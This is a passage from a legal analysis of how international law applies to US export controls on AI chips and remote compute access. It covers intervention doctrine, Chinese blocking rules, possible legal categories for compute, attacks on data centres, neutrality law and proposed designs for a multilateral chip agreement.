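The United States can force that choice on the Johor data centre's owner because a state may normally stop trading with anyone. The leading authority is *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The Court held that a state need not continue trade relations "longer than it sees fit to do so" unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it.

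A treaty did limit the United States in that case. The two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce in a 1956 treaty of friendship, which either could end with a year's notice. The United States gave notice and imposed a trade embargo on the same day, 1 May 1985. The Court ruled that the embargo broke the treaty, which still had a year to run. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the Court judged for itself whether the embargo was necessary and found no evidence that it was.

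For chips, the main promises of this kind are in the WTO agreements, whose security exception is looser because it refers to what a member "considers" necessary. China also accuses Washington of breaking a more recent promise. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as complaining that the remote access rule departs from the consensus between Trump and Xi. But an understanding between leaders is legally binding on their states only if they meant it to be. The known terms of the Trump-Xi truce suspend particular measures, such as the affiliates rule, and apparently include no general promise to stop tightening chip controls.

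### The ban on intervention

Where no treaty applies, the main limit is the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. In Nicaragua's case, the Court defined prohibited intervention as coercive pressure on a state over a matter it may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy.

The Court relied partly on declarations of the UN General Assembly, including the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970. That declaration condemns economic as well as political measures that coerce a state into giving up control over its sovereign rights. Assembly declarations don't bind states by themselves, but they can be evidence of custom. In 1965 the United States had dismissed an earlier declaration on intervention as "only a statement of political intention". It made no similar statement about the 1970 declaration, which repeated the essentials of the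 earlier one, and the Court treated this as a sign that the United States accepted the rule.

Nicaragua complained about both military and economic pressure. The United States had trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, and the Court found this a clear breach of the rule. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90% and imposed the embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court rejected that argument in one sentence, without giving reasons.

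That ruling is a serious obstacle to calling chip denial intervention. The Court had quoted a 1985 presidential report to Congress stating that the United States sought to change the Nicaraguan government's policy and behaviour. The judges therefore knew that the United States wanted to influence choices protected by the rule against intervention, and they still found that the economic measures did not breach it. But they referred only to "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of", so more severe pressure could lead to a different result.

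### Refusing to sell chips to China

China's government regularly uses the language of coercion. In 2022 it called the original U.S. chip controls "technological bullying", according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the American Journal of International Law. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun applied that phrase to the remote access rule. He complained that Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries and suppressing its high-tech industries, but he did not name any decision that Washington was trying to make Beijing take or reverse.

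This omission matters because coercion usually involves a demand, and a plain refusal to sell H200s to China doesn't include one. China can't obtain the chips by changing its foreign policy, because the purpose of the refusal is to keep it from having them.

Coercion can also mean, more broadly, depriving a state of the power to decide for itself, as the contras would have done by overthrowing Nicaragua's government. China could argue that the controls deprive it of the power to decide how its economy develops. But China can still pursue AI, and does, with Chinese chips and the foreign ones it can get. The controls make that policy slower and more expensive. If that were enough for coercion, most embargoes would count as intervention, including the one against Nicaragua.

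China has a better argument about the controls' reach. Nicaragua lost its trade with the United States but could still buy from other countries. The foreign direct product rule also stops companies in Taiwan and South Korea from selling to China. A state's freedom to refuse to trade doesn't obviously include a freedom to stop other countries from trading, and the Court did not have to consider this kind of pressure. Even so, a judge who objected to it would probably find it easier to rule that the United States had no jurisdiction over the foreign seller than to expand the definition of coercion.

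A state claiming unlawful intervention would probably have to show that another state made a demand about a protected choice and applied pressure so severe that refusing was unrealistic. Suppose a country's hospitals and power grid depended on chips rented from American companies, and Washington threatened to cut them off unless the country left a military alliance. The country would have a much stronger case than if Washington had refused to sell it next year's chips.

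### Chips in exchange for new export laws

The United States has made demands of this kind on countries other than China. The AI Diffusion Rule offered to double a tier 2 country's chip quota if the country aligned its export controls with those of the United States. This condition concerned a protected choice, since each state may decide its own export laws.

Whether the offer was coercive depends on the starting point. A country with no right to any chips loses nothing if Washington offers it 50,000 more on conditions. But in 2024 Polish buyers could import H100s without an American licence. The rule would have capped Poland's purchases, then offered to relax the cap if Poland changed its laws. To a Polish official, that would have looked more like a threat to take something away. The Nicaragua ruling favours the American view, since the United States had also cut existing aid to Nicaragua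 and existing imports of its sugar, and the Court didn't treat the loss as coercion.

The MATCH Act would come closer to coercion, because it threatens Dutch and Japanese toolmakers unless their governments tighten their export rules. BIS's warning to countries that tolerate evasion is similar, because it presses Malaysia to police its data centres' customers, and whether to do so is a decision about Malaysian law.

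Even these threats are much milder than support for an armed rebellion. If they were illegal, a lot of ordinary trade bargaining would be illegal too. In the Busan truce, for example, the United States and China each suspended export restrictions in return for concessions from the other. If one government was coercing the other, it seems that both were.

### A hierarchy of states

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, makes a different objection in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the United States created a legal hierarchy of countries without their consent by sorting them into three tiers of chip access. Most countries were in the middle tier and had no international forum where they could challenge this. In Kumar's view, the system undermined the sovereign equality of states, which the UN Charter recognises, and the right to development.

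He compares the tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. The comparison shows a weakness in his argument. The non-nuclear members accepted duties by joining that treaty, whereas the chip tiers regulated exporters and anyone else who handled the chips, and placed no legal duty on the countries in them.

Sovereign equality means that states have the same basic legal rights. It doesn't require a government to treat all other states alike, and governments routinely sell allies weapons that they refuse to sell to others. If general international law already required equal treatment in trade, the GATT would not have needed Article I.

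With the tiers rescinded, Kumar's argument matters in practice only if it applies to the remote access rule. Part of it no longer fits, because the new rule sets no national quota. A Malaysian university can use as much computing power as it can buy, provided its suppliers get their licences. BIS has also justified singling out Malaysia and four other countries by citing the risk that chips will end up in China.

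Kumar wants at least a public and principled basis for such classifications, a real say for the affected states and a way to have decisions reviewed. The remote access rule partly meets the first demand. Foreign governments can presumably comment on this rule, but Kumar says the Diffusion Rule's comment period gave them no meaningful chance to contest the basic premises. BIS also hasn't promised any of the five countries a way off the list.

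His complaint about hierarchy is most persuasive against the exemption for American-owned recipients, which favours foreign firms over Malaysian ones in Malaysia itself. The risk of diversion may explain some of this, since BIS can punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian company. But even if the exemption is unfair to Malaysian companies, it doesn't reduce Malaysia's legal rights as a state.

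### The right to development and UN votes

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 8 states abstaining. Under the declaration, development is a right of individuals and peoples, and states should cooperate to remove obstacles to it. The declaration isn't binding, and it doesn't oblige any state to supply a particular technology. The UN Human Rights Council sent the Assembly a draft treaty on the subject in 2023, which suggests that supporters of the right don't think the declaration is enough. Kumar acknowledges that the declaration has not prevented arrangements that "effectively cancel" the right.

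The Assembly also regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", a term its members mostly use for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council's approval. In June 2025 it created an annual day against them, with more than a hundred states in favour and about fifty, mostly Western, opposed. In October 2025 it voted 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions, to call for an end to the American embargo on Cuba.

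These votes show that most governments oppose such measures, but they are weak evidence of a ban under customary international law, because states don't act consistently with them. Many states that impose sanctions vote against the general resolutions, and some that vote in favor, including China, restrict trade for political reasons themselves. The Cuba votes are more one-sided, but they concern a single embargo that covers far more than one technology.

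### What an affected state may do in return

A government that objects to chip controls can respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but break no rule, without having to prove that the controls are illegal. In Nicaragua's case, the Court refused to read even a treaty of friendship as a ban on every unfriendly act. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reports that China barred 46 American companies from government procurement in June 2026. This is probably retorsion, because the GATT's rules against discrimination largely exclude government purchasing.

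A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but is lawful because it answers another state's breach of international law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must normally first ask the other to stop and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and must end when the breach does. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the victim of the alleged intervention could have taken countermeasures, so the United States could not take them on El Salvador's behalf.

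China therefore can't justify its restrictions as countermeasures unless the American controls are illegal. If they break only WTO rules, China also needs the WTO's permission to retaliate, as its members have agreed. China often justifies its restrictions on other grounds. When it tightened controls on drone parts for the United States in August 2026, Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) called this a countermeasure, but the commerce ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. China then doesn't have to prove an American breach, but it becomes harder to dismiss the same justification when BIS uses it.

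China also makes the kind of jurisdictional claim it rejects. On the day of the procurement ban, it put ten American companies on its export control list, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. According to Tao and Qi, the order forbids people and institutions in any country to supply those companies with Chinese-origin goods with both civilian and military uses. Even if the order were a valid countermeasure against the United States, it would not justify regulating a trader in Japan, because Japan had done China no wrong.

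### Laws against obeying foreign controls

Britain used a blocking law in the Siberian pipeline dispute, and the EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions that affected European trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU's regulation forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign laws and lets them claim damages for losses those laws cause. It would apply to American chip controls only if the EU added them to the list.

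China issued its own blocking rules in 2021. Its commerce ministry first used them on 2 May 2026, when it ordered companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil (Yilmaz, 2026, *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*). Global Times' *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order* defended the order by citing the EU's regulation and the sovereign equality of states.

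In April 2026 China added two decrees. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) explains that one of them, Decree 835, lets the justice ministry decide whether a foreign measure is "improper" extraterritorial jurisdiction. The ministry must consider whether the measure conforms to international law, how closely the foreign state is connected with the conduct, and how much the measure harms China. If it finds the measure improper, it can forbid people in China to comply. It can also put foreign companies that help implement the measure on a Malicious Entity List, which can lead to frozen assets, fines and trade bans. The decree also lets Chinese companies sue for losses caused by someone else's compliance with the measure.

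The justice ministry first used the decree against the EU. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that the ministry objected in May to the European investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and in August to that of the online retailer JD.com. The decree's reference to international law does not guarantee a neutral decision, because the ministry itself judges the foreign measure.

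Decree 834 protects supply chains. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) says the decree is worded so broadly that a company could face an investigation or countermeasures for ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions. In the Johor example, the Malaysian owner might end its contract with the Chinese customer for this reason if BIS refused it a licence. If the justice ministry had declared the remote access rule improper, the customer could try to sue the owner in China, though Mondaq says it is unclear when Chinese courts would have jurisdiction over a foreign defendant.

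How much this would worry the owner depends on its business. If it buys its batteries and power equipment from China, a Chinese trade ban could be costly. If its only link to China is one customer, losing its supply of Nvidia chips is a far greater threat than the ban.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Since December 2023 the EU has also had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. It applies when a foreign government restricts, or threatens to restrict, trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular measure. The European Commission investigates, and the member states' governments decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. The EU must then try to negotiate a solution before it imposes measures such as tariffs, export restrictions or limits on access to public contracts.

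If the United States refused to sell chips to the EU as it does to China, the refusal would not meet this definition, because it would come with no demand for a change of policy. The threat in the MATCH Act fits much better, since it is meant to make the Netherlands change its export rules. The instrument lets the EU decide on retaliation more quickly, but it gives the EU no new rights against the United States, because any response must still comply with international law.

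### China's response since November 2026

China has not yet carried out the countermeasures it threatened over the remote access rule. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, told Bloomberg that Beijing was having "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. He said China still had many options and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies.

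On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots, which take effect on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) links them to American restrictions on foreign robots from July rather than to chips. The MATCH Act may provoke a stronger reaction. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the bill's limits on chipmaking equipment would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

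## Which existing legal category could fit computing power

China's and Malaysia's complaints about the chip controls are weak partly because neither country had a right to the chips. If international law entitled every state to some of the world's compute, withholding it could be a breach whatever the motive. States already have rights of this kind to river water and radio frequencies, and a claim to share in the proceeds of deep-sea mining. Lawyers could argue by analogy that compute belongs in one of these categories, or states could put it there by treaty.

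Any legal category for computing power would have to fit something that is made in factories, is owned mostly by private companies, loses much of its value within a few years, and can be located in one country while serving customers in another.

### Natural resources

In 1962 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1803, on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, by 87 votes to 2. Newly independent states wanted control of the mines and oil fields that foreign companies had acquired under colonial rule. The resolution recognises the right of peoples and nations to dispose of their natural wealth for the benefit of their own population. It allows a government to take over a foreign company's mine for reasons such as security or public utility if it pays appropriate compensation. In 2005 the International Court of Justice accepted the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural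 resources as customary law.

Permanent sovereignty over natural resources applies only to resources that occur naturally within a state's territory. China can therefore claim it over minerals such as gallium ore, but the United States can't claim it over chips such as the H200. This matters less than it seems to, because when China relied on the principle in the rare earths case, the WTO panel agreed that China had sovereignty over its minerals but held that it still had to follow the trade rules it had accepted.

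Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that governments increasingly treat compute as a "geostrategic resource". Many governments now have plans for "sovereign" AI, but these are mostly plans to build data centres, not legal claims under resolution 1803. A broader General Assembly text from 1974, the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, extends permanent sovereignty to all of a state's "wealth" and "economic activities", which would include a data centre. But the Charter isn't binding, and the United States and five other Western states voted against it.

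Even if the principle covered compute, it would favour states that already have compute over those that need it. Malaysia could nationalise the chips in Johor and compensate their owner, but it can already do that with other property on its territory, and it would gain no right to buy more chips. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, would have another argument for keeping it.

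### Shared rivers and the Johor example

A Chinese company that depends on chips in Johor needs a claim to something in another state's territory, and the law on rivers provides one. Under the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, in force since 2014, states that share a river must use it in an equitable and reasonable way and take all appropriate measures to avoid causing each other significant harm. What is equitable depends on geography, social and economic needs, how many people depend on the water, existing and potential uses, and whether there are alternatives. A state planning a dam that could seriously affect its neighbours must notify them and normally give them six months to reply.

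Several of these factors would also be sensible to consider for compute. However, there is no well-known proposal to apply the convention to it, and the Johor example shows why this would be difficult. The convention covers connected bodies of water that form a physical whole and lie partly in different states, so applying it by analogy would first require deciding what corresponds to the water.

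If the rental service is treated as the water, Malaysia is upstream and China is downstream, so Malaysia would have to consider China's needs before cutting off the rental. The United States would be outside the river system, and so outside the rules, because neither the chips nor the customer is on its territory, even though the rental depends on its licence.

If the chips are what flows, the United States and Taiwan are upstream, Malaysia is in the middle and China is downstream. This reflects the balance of power more closely, but it makes the whole semiconductor industry the "river". Because China supplies gallium and rare earths, it would also be upstream of everyone else, and the flow would be circular.

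Another possible analogy is cross-border pollution. The United States fears that a customer could train a model in Johor and use it against Americans. By this analogy, the United States is like a country that receives its neighbour's polluted water, and Malaysia must take measures to protect it. Malaysia already has a similar duty without the analogy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. But that duty depends on what Malaysia knows, and it would be unlikely to require a licence for every large rental to a Chinese company.

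Even if the states agreed that Malaysia was upstream and China downstream, losing the 1,000 H200s would not significantly harm China, because they are only about 0.04% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. The loss might ruin the Malaysian owner, but the convention protects states' uses of a river, and a company would need its government to take up the case.

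A fair division would therefore have to cover far more than one data centre, and no natural boundary limits which countries could claim a share. Geography determines which states are on a river, but the data centre's owner in Johor can replace a Chinese customer with a Brazilian one in a day, which would make Brazil the downstream state.

China would gain if the rule of equitable use in the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention were applied to compute, but it voted against that convention. China is upstream on the Mekong and several other rivers, and it objected that the text failed to affirm a state's sovereignty over the water in its own territory. The United States would presumably raise a similar objection to applying the rule to chips.

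### The common heritage of mankind

Some resources lie outside every state's territory. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over them, companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them, and the Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the benefits. The 1979 Moon Agreement applies the same idea to the Moon's natural resources, but it has fewer than 20 parties, not including the United States, Russia or China.

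Compute fails the basic test of lying outside national jurisdiction, because every data centre on land is in some state's territory. Putting one in orbit wouldn't help, since the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Private ownership of chips is a second obstacle. Even minerals from the seabed belong to the mining company once it has lawfully recovered them, so a chip containing deep-sea copper would be ordinary property.

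The history of the seabed rules is a discouraging precedent for sharing compute in this way. The 1982 text obliged mining companies to sell their technology on fair commercial terms to the Authority's own mining enterprise if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. The United States and other industrial states objected to this and to other parts of the mining rules. To win them over, governments dropped the obligation in 1994, but the United States still hasn't joined. States that would not promise to share the machines for mining something nobody owned are unlikely to promise to share AI chips that their own companies already own.

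States sometimes use the phrase "heritage of humanity" loosely. In 1997 UNESCO applied it to the human genome "in a symbolic sense". States could apply it to computing power in the same way, but that would not give anyone a legal right to chips.

### Radio frequencies and orbits

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, describes radio frequencies and satellite orbits as "limited natural resources". Members must use them efficiently and economically so that all countries can have equitable access, taking into account the special needs of developing countries.

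Governments first agree which services may use which frequencies. A state that wants to operate a satellite then files its plans with the ITU and coordinates with the states whose signals it might disturb. Once the ITU has recorded the state's frequencies, later users must avoid interfering with them. The state generally has seven years to start using the frequencies, or it loses its claim to them. Developing countries complained that first come, first served would leave them with nothing, so in 1988 governments reserved an orbital position in certain frequency bands for every member, whether or not it had a satellite.

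The allocation of radio frequencies is in some ways a good model for compute. Private companies do much of the transmitting, and an unused hour on a frequency, like an unused hour on a chip, can't be recovered. A rule that makes states use their share or lose it would suit hardware that ages quickly.

Governments share radio frequencies because two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so even the most powerful state needs its neighbours to cooperate. A data centre in Virginia, however, works equally well whether or not there is one in Johor. The United States would therefore get much less in return for accepting limits on its compute than it gets for accepting limits on its transmitters.

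The ITU allocates only permission to transmit, so a country with a reserved orbital position still has to find someone to sell it a satellite, and many satellite parts are under American export controls. An equivalent plan for compute would give each country permission to buy a certain number of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's national quotas did roughly that, but the United States set them alone, to cap countries' purchases rather than guarantee them a minimum.

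### Fissile material

Fissile material has become the most popular comparison for AI chips because the two are similar in several ways. Plutonium and enriched uranium are manufactured, unlike rivers and radio frequencies. Countries make them in a few expensive plants, partly for peaceful use, and a small group of suppliers has the necessary equipment.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that an international body could track chips worldwide, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors fissile material, and check whether AI developers were using their compute as they claimed. They note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an agency to verify compute. Shivam Kumar, in a Völkerrechtsblog article, calls the IAEA a "proof of concept" for oversight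 of compute but not a template, because its inspections burden states without nuclear weapons far more than those with them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, meaning checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Members may not supply those states with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. In return, all members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and should cooperate in providing it. A similar treaty for compute could cover AI chips and the machines that make them.

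The comparison with nuclear material is weaker as a way to measure danger. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in production. There is no comparable threshold for chips, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. The main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a chip is usually out of date for frontier training within four or five years. A register of chips would therefore need constant revision.

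Inspectors can also identify plutonium by its radiation, but a chip training a cyberweapon looks just like one training a translation program. Inspectors would have to check facts about the training run itself without exposing the developer's secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes such facts as possible subjects for verification.

European states have gone beyond safeguards to common ownership. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, gives it ownership of the special fissile materials in its member states that are subject to its safeguards. Companies may use and consume the material they lawfully hold. The treaty also forbids practices that would give some users privileged access to nuclear supplies. Governments can therefore agree to put a manufactured, commercially valuable product under common ownership. For compute,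 the agreement of the United States would matter most, since most AI chips are on its territory.

Treating compute like fissile material would probably strengthen the case for export controls. The right to peaceful nuclear energy does not entitle a country to any particular amount of uranium, and suppliers often refuse sales they consider risky. A similar treaty on chips would give the United States an international legal basis for restrictions it now imposes under its own law. Importing countries would benefit only if they negotiated a definite promise of supply in return for accepting checks.

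### Global public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can be kept from using it. The eradication of smallpox is a global example. Computing power meets neither condition, because two customers can't use the full capacity of an H200 chip at the same time, and the operator can shut out either of them by closing an account.

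A published AI model comes closer, since anyone can copy it without taking it from anyone else. But people need computing power to run the copy, so publishing models doesn't remove the shortage of computing power.

In politics, calling something a "global public good" usually means that everyone ought to benefit from it. The Chinese government said in a 2025 action plan that AI could be an "international public good". According to Bernabei and colleagues, the UN's AI advisory body has called for "federated access" to compute, and an early draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact promised to foster cooperation on compute among developing countries. Such statements may help raise money for shared data centres, but they create no right to compute, because no general rule of international law attaches duties to the term.

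| Category | Test for belonging | What follows | Proposed for compute? | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resource | Natural wealth in a state's territory | The state controls it and compensates owners if it takes it over | Only loosely, in talk of sovereign AI | No, because chips are manufactured |
| Shared watercourse | Connected waters in several states | Equitable use and measures against significant harm | No well-known proposal | Poorly, because no fixed group of states shares compute |
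| Common heritage | Resources beyond national jurisdiction | No sovereignty, and shared benefits | No well-known proposal | No, because data centres are under national jurisdiction |
| Frequencies and orbits | Limited resource that needs coordination | Agreed allocation and equitable access | No well-known proposal | Partly, but data centres don't interfere with each other |
| Fissile material | Material usable in nuclear weapons | Safeguards and conditions on supply | Yes, by Bernabei and colleagues and others | Best of the six, but only through a new treaty |
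| Global public good | Use by one leaves enough for all, and nobody can be excluded | No general legal duties | As a political aim, mainly for AI as a whole | No in economics; as a political label it has no legal effect |

### Data embassies

Two states can also agree to give particular computers a protected status. Estonia, which runs much of its government online, wanted copies of its most important data somewhere an invader or a cyberattack at home could not reach, and it chose Luxembourg. According to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, part of the Estonian government's cloud has been in a high-security data centre there since 2018, and Monaco has since set up a similar arrangement.

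The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives, but Estonia and Luxembourg did not think it covered a separate server room well enough, so they wrote similar protections for one in the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017). Luxembourg's police, courts and soldiers may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, though approval is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. No one can seize Estonia's equipment through legal proceedings. The data count as Estonian state archives, and Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own. e-Estonia (2020), the country's digital promotion service, calls the result "something completely new under international law".

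Luxembourg keeps a good deal of control. Estonia rents the space, may use it only for the agreed purpose, and remains subject to Luxembourg's law where international and EU law leave gaps. Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. That is plenty of time to move a database, but only about half as long as a leading AI chip stays useful for training frontier models. If Estonia had a large AI cluster in Luxembourg, it could lose the site before getting full value from the hardware.

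The agreement does not mention the companies that make the equipment or the states that control its export. It binds only Estonia and Luxembourg, so neither could use it to make the United States license new chips. If China and Malaysia signed a similar agreement for the site in Johor, BIS could still refuse to license the chips.

An inviolable building might even make BIS more likely to refuse an export license. American agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials, but Malaysian officials could not take them into a Chinese data embassy without China's consent. Before sending any chips, a supplier state might ask for a right to inspect the building, which would remove part of the protection that makes a data embassy attractive.

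Other governments have applied the idea to ordinary customers. A 2018 Bahraini law lets data that foreign cloud customers store in Bahrain be governed by the law of their home country. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would apply foreign law to data in several kinds of data centre, some for foreign governments and one for companies' customers. These laws can reassure customers who fear searches by the host government, but they don't remove American controls on the chips.

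Commercial data centres may also count in law as foreign investments. Leeds Beckett University (2026) counts 2,660 international investment agreements in force and asks whether Amazon could use them to claim compensation for damage to its data centres in the Gulf. These agreements typically promise foreign investors compensation for expropriation and some protection from physical harm, and let them take the host state to arbitration. Investment law suits computing power much better than the law of rivers, because it was designed for private property on another state's territory. But it protects foreign owners against the host state, so it doesn't cover the Malaysian owner in Johor, who is not a foreign investor in Malaysia and has no investment in the United States that BIS has harmed.

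### When a data centre becomes a military target

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a third in Bahrain was damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, and its Revolutionary Guards said the centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attacks badly affected two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region at once. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran.

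Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Everything else is civilian, and nobody may target it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

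The most detailed analysis, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, applies this test to the individual building. A data centre is a military objective only if the armed forces are using it, or are going to use it, for something such as analysing intelligence or running military AI. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough. Past training doesn't count either, so a cluster that an army used last year to train a targeting model is a civilian object if it now serves online shops.

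The attacker must establish this before the strike and, if in doubt, treat the building as civilian. Iranian state media said the attacks were meant "to identify the role" of the data centres, which would not be a lawful reason to hit them.

Many data centres have both military and civilian customers. If a tenth of the servers in a building run military software, the whole building can be a military objective, but attacking it is still illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to the civilian servers as part of that harm, while the United States and Israel do not if the attacker can't hit the military servers separately. Both approaches count foreseeable deaths from a hospital losing its computer systems, but not the inconvenience of being unable to use a banking app.

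In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) argue that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes because there was no public sign that the armed forces were using the Gulf sites. They also argue that bombing a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate even if some of its servers are military. Just Security reaches no verdict because too little is known about how the centres were used and what Iran knew. Its caution is reasonable, but the presumption of civilian status supports Moffet and Travers's view unless evidence of military use emerges.

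Both analyses recommend that governments separate military from civilian computing where possible. In *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, Inverarity (2026) calls for a new international framework to protect data centres and seabed cables. A data embassy offers little protection in war. Luxembourg promised to keep intruders out of Estonia's server room, but a third state at war with Estonia is not a party to that agreement.

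### Chips and rentals in a neutral country

Military computing can also take place in a country that is not at war. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that a belligerent might then attack data centres in neutral states, which would widen the conflict. If China were at war and Malaysia stayed neutral, Malaysia would need to know whether it could let Chinese customers keep using the chips in Johor.

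The main treaty is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), signed at The Hague. Under Article 7, a neutral state need not stop private companies from exporting arms, or anything else "of use to an army or a fleet", to a belligerent. That wording seems broad enough to cover AI chips, and *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) gives computer chips as a possible example. If so, Malaysia could let its companies sell chips to China during a war in which China was a belligerent and Malaysia was neutral.

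A neutral government may not supply war material itself. The distinction between state and private supply was easier to draw when governments left the arms trade alone. Now many chip exports need a licence, and state-backed companies such as Humain own data centres. Germany's military manual treats a government's permission for a private arms export as a breach of neutrality. Cordey and Kohler doubt that this is the general rule, and another manual by international experts rejects the German view.

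Rented computing power is harder to classify. Article 8 lets a neutral state leave telegraph and telephone cables open to the belligerents, even if private companies own them. Anyone can pay to use a public cloud service, as with a cable, but a cable only carries messages, while a data centre can turn drone footage into a list of targets. Under Articles 3 and 5, Malaysia also may not let a belligerent use a communications installation that the belligerent built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. An ordinary rental in Johor is closer to the permitted cable, though a closed data centre that China's army had built there for military communications would be closer to the forbidden installation.

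Article 9 creates a problem for American controls. A neutral state that restricts exports or communications must treat both sides equally and ensure that private cable owners do the same. Suppose the United States and China were at war, and the Malaysian owner cut off its Chinese customers to satisfy BIS but kept serving American ones. If cloud services count as cables, Malaysia would have to make the owner treat both sides alike. Cordey and Kohler discuss a similar case from 2008, when an American company hosted Georgian government websites during Georgia's war with Russia. They leave open whether the United States then had to ensure that Russia could get the same service.

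It is uncertain how much of this law still binds states. The convention applies only if all the belligerents are parties, although states accept many of its rules as custom. *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026) describes a dispute over whether compulsory neutrality survived the UN Charter. Many governments that stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine have restricted chip exports to Russia while arming Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment of the belligerents.

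The Security Council can override neutrality by ordering an embargo that every UN member state must follow. It could not do so in a war between China and the United States unless both agreed, because each has a veto.

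## How an international agreement on chips could work

Existing law gives no state a claim to another state's computing power. The rules on fissile material come closest to fitting chips, but only a new treaty could apply them. Governments, UN bodies and researchers have tried or proposed four designs for cooperation:

| Design | What it controls | Who joins | What members gain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
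| Suppliers' arrangement | Exports to outsiders | States with chipmakers or toolmakers | No member takes the sales another gives up | One member blocks new controls, or outsiders build their own industry |
| Inspection agency | How members use their chips | Suppliers and buyers | Buyers get chips, and suppliers learn how buyers use them | The states with most of the chips refuse inspectors |
| Treaty with caps | The size of training runs or chip clusters | At least the United States and China | Each knows its rival is holding back too | Someone trains in secret, or training becomes too cheap to police |
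| Shared access | Who may use a common pool of compute | Any state | Computing time | Donors give too little, or a supplier state refuses licences |

### Suppliers acting together

In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep weapons and militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. CoCom had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, and each member applied the lists through its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others.

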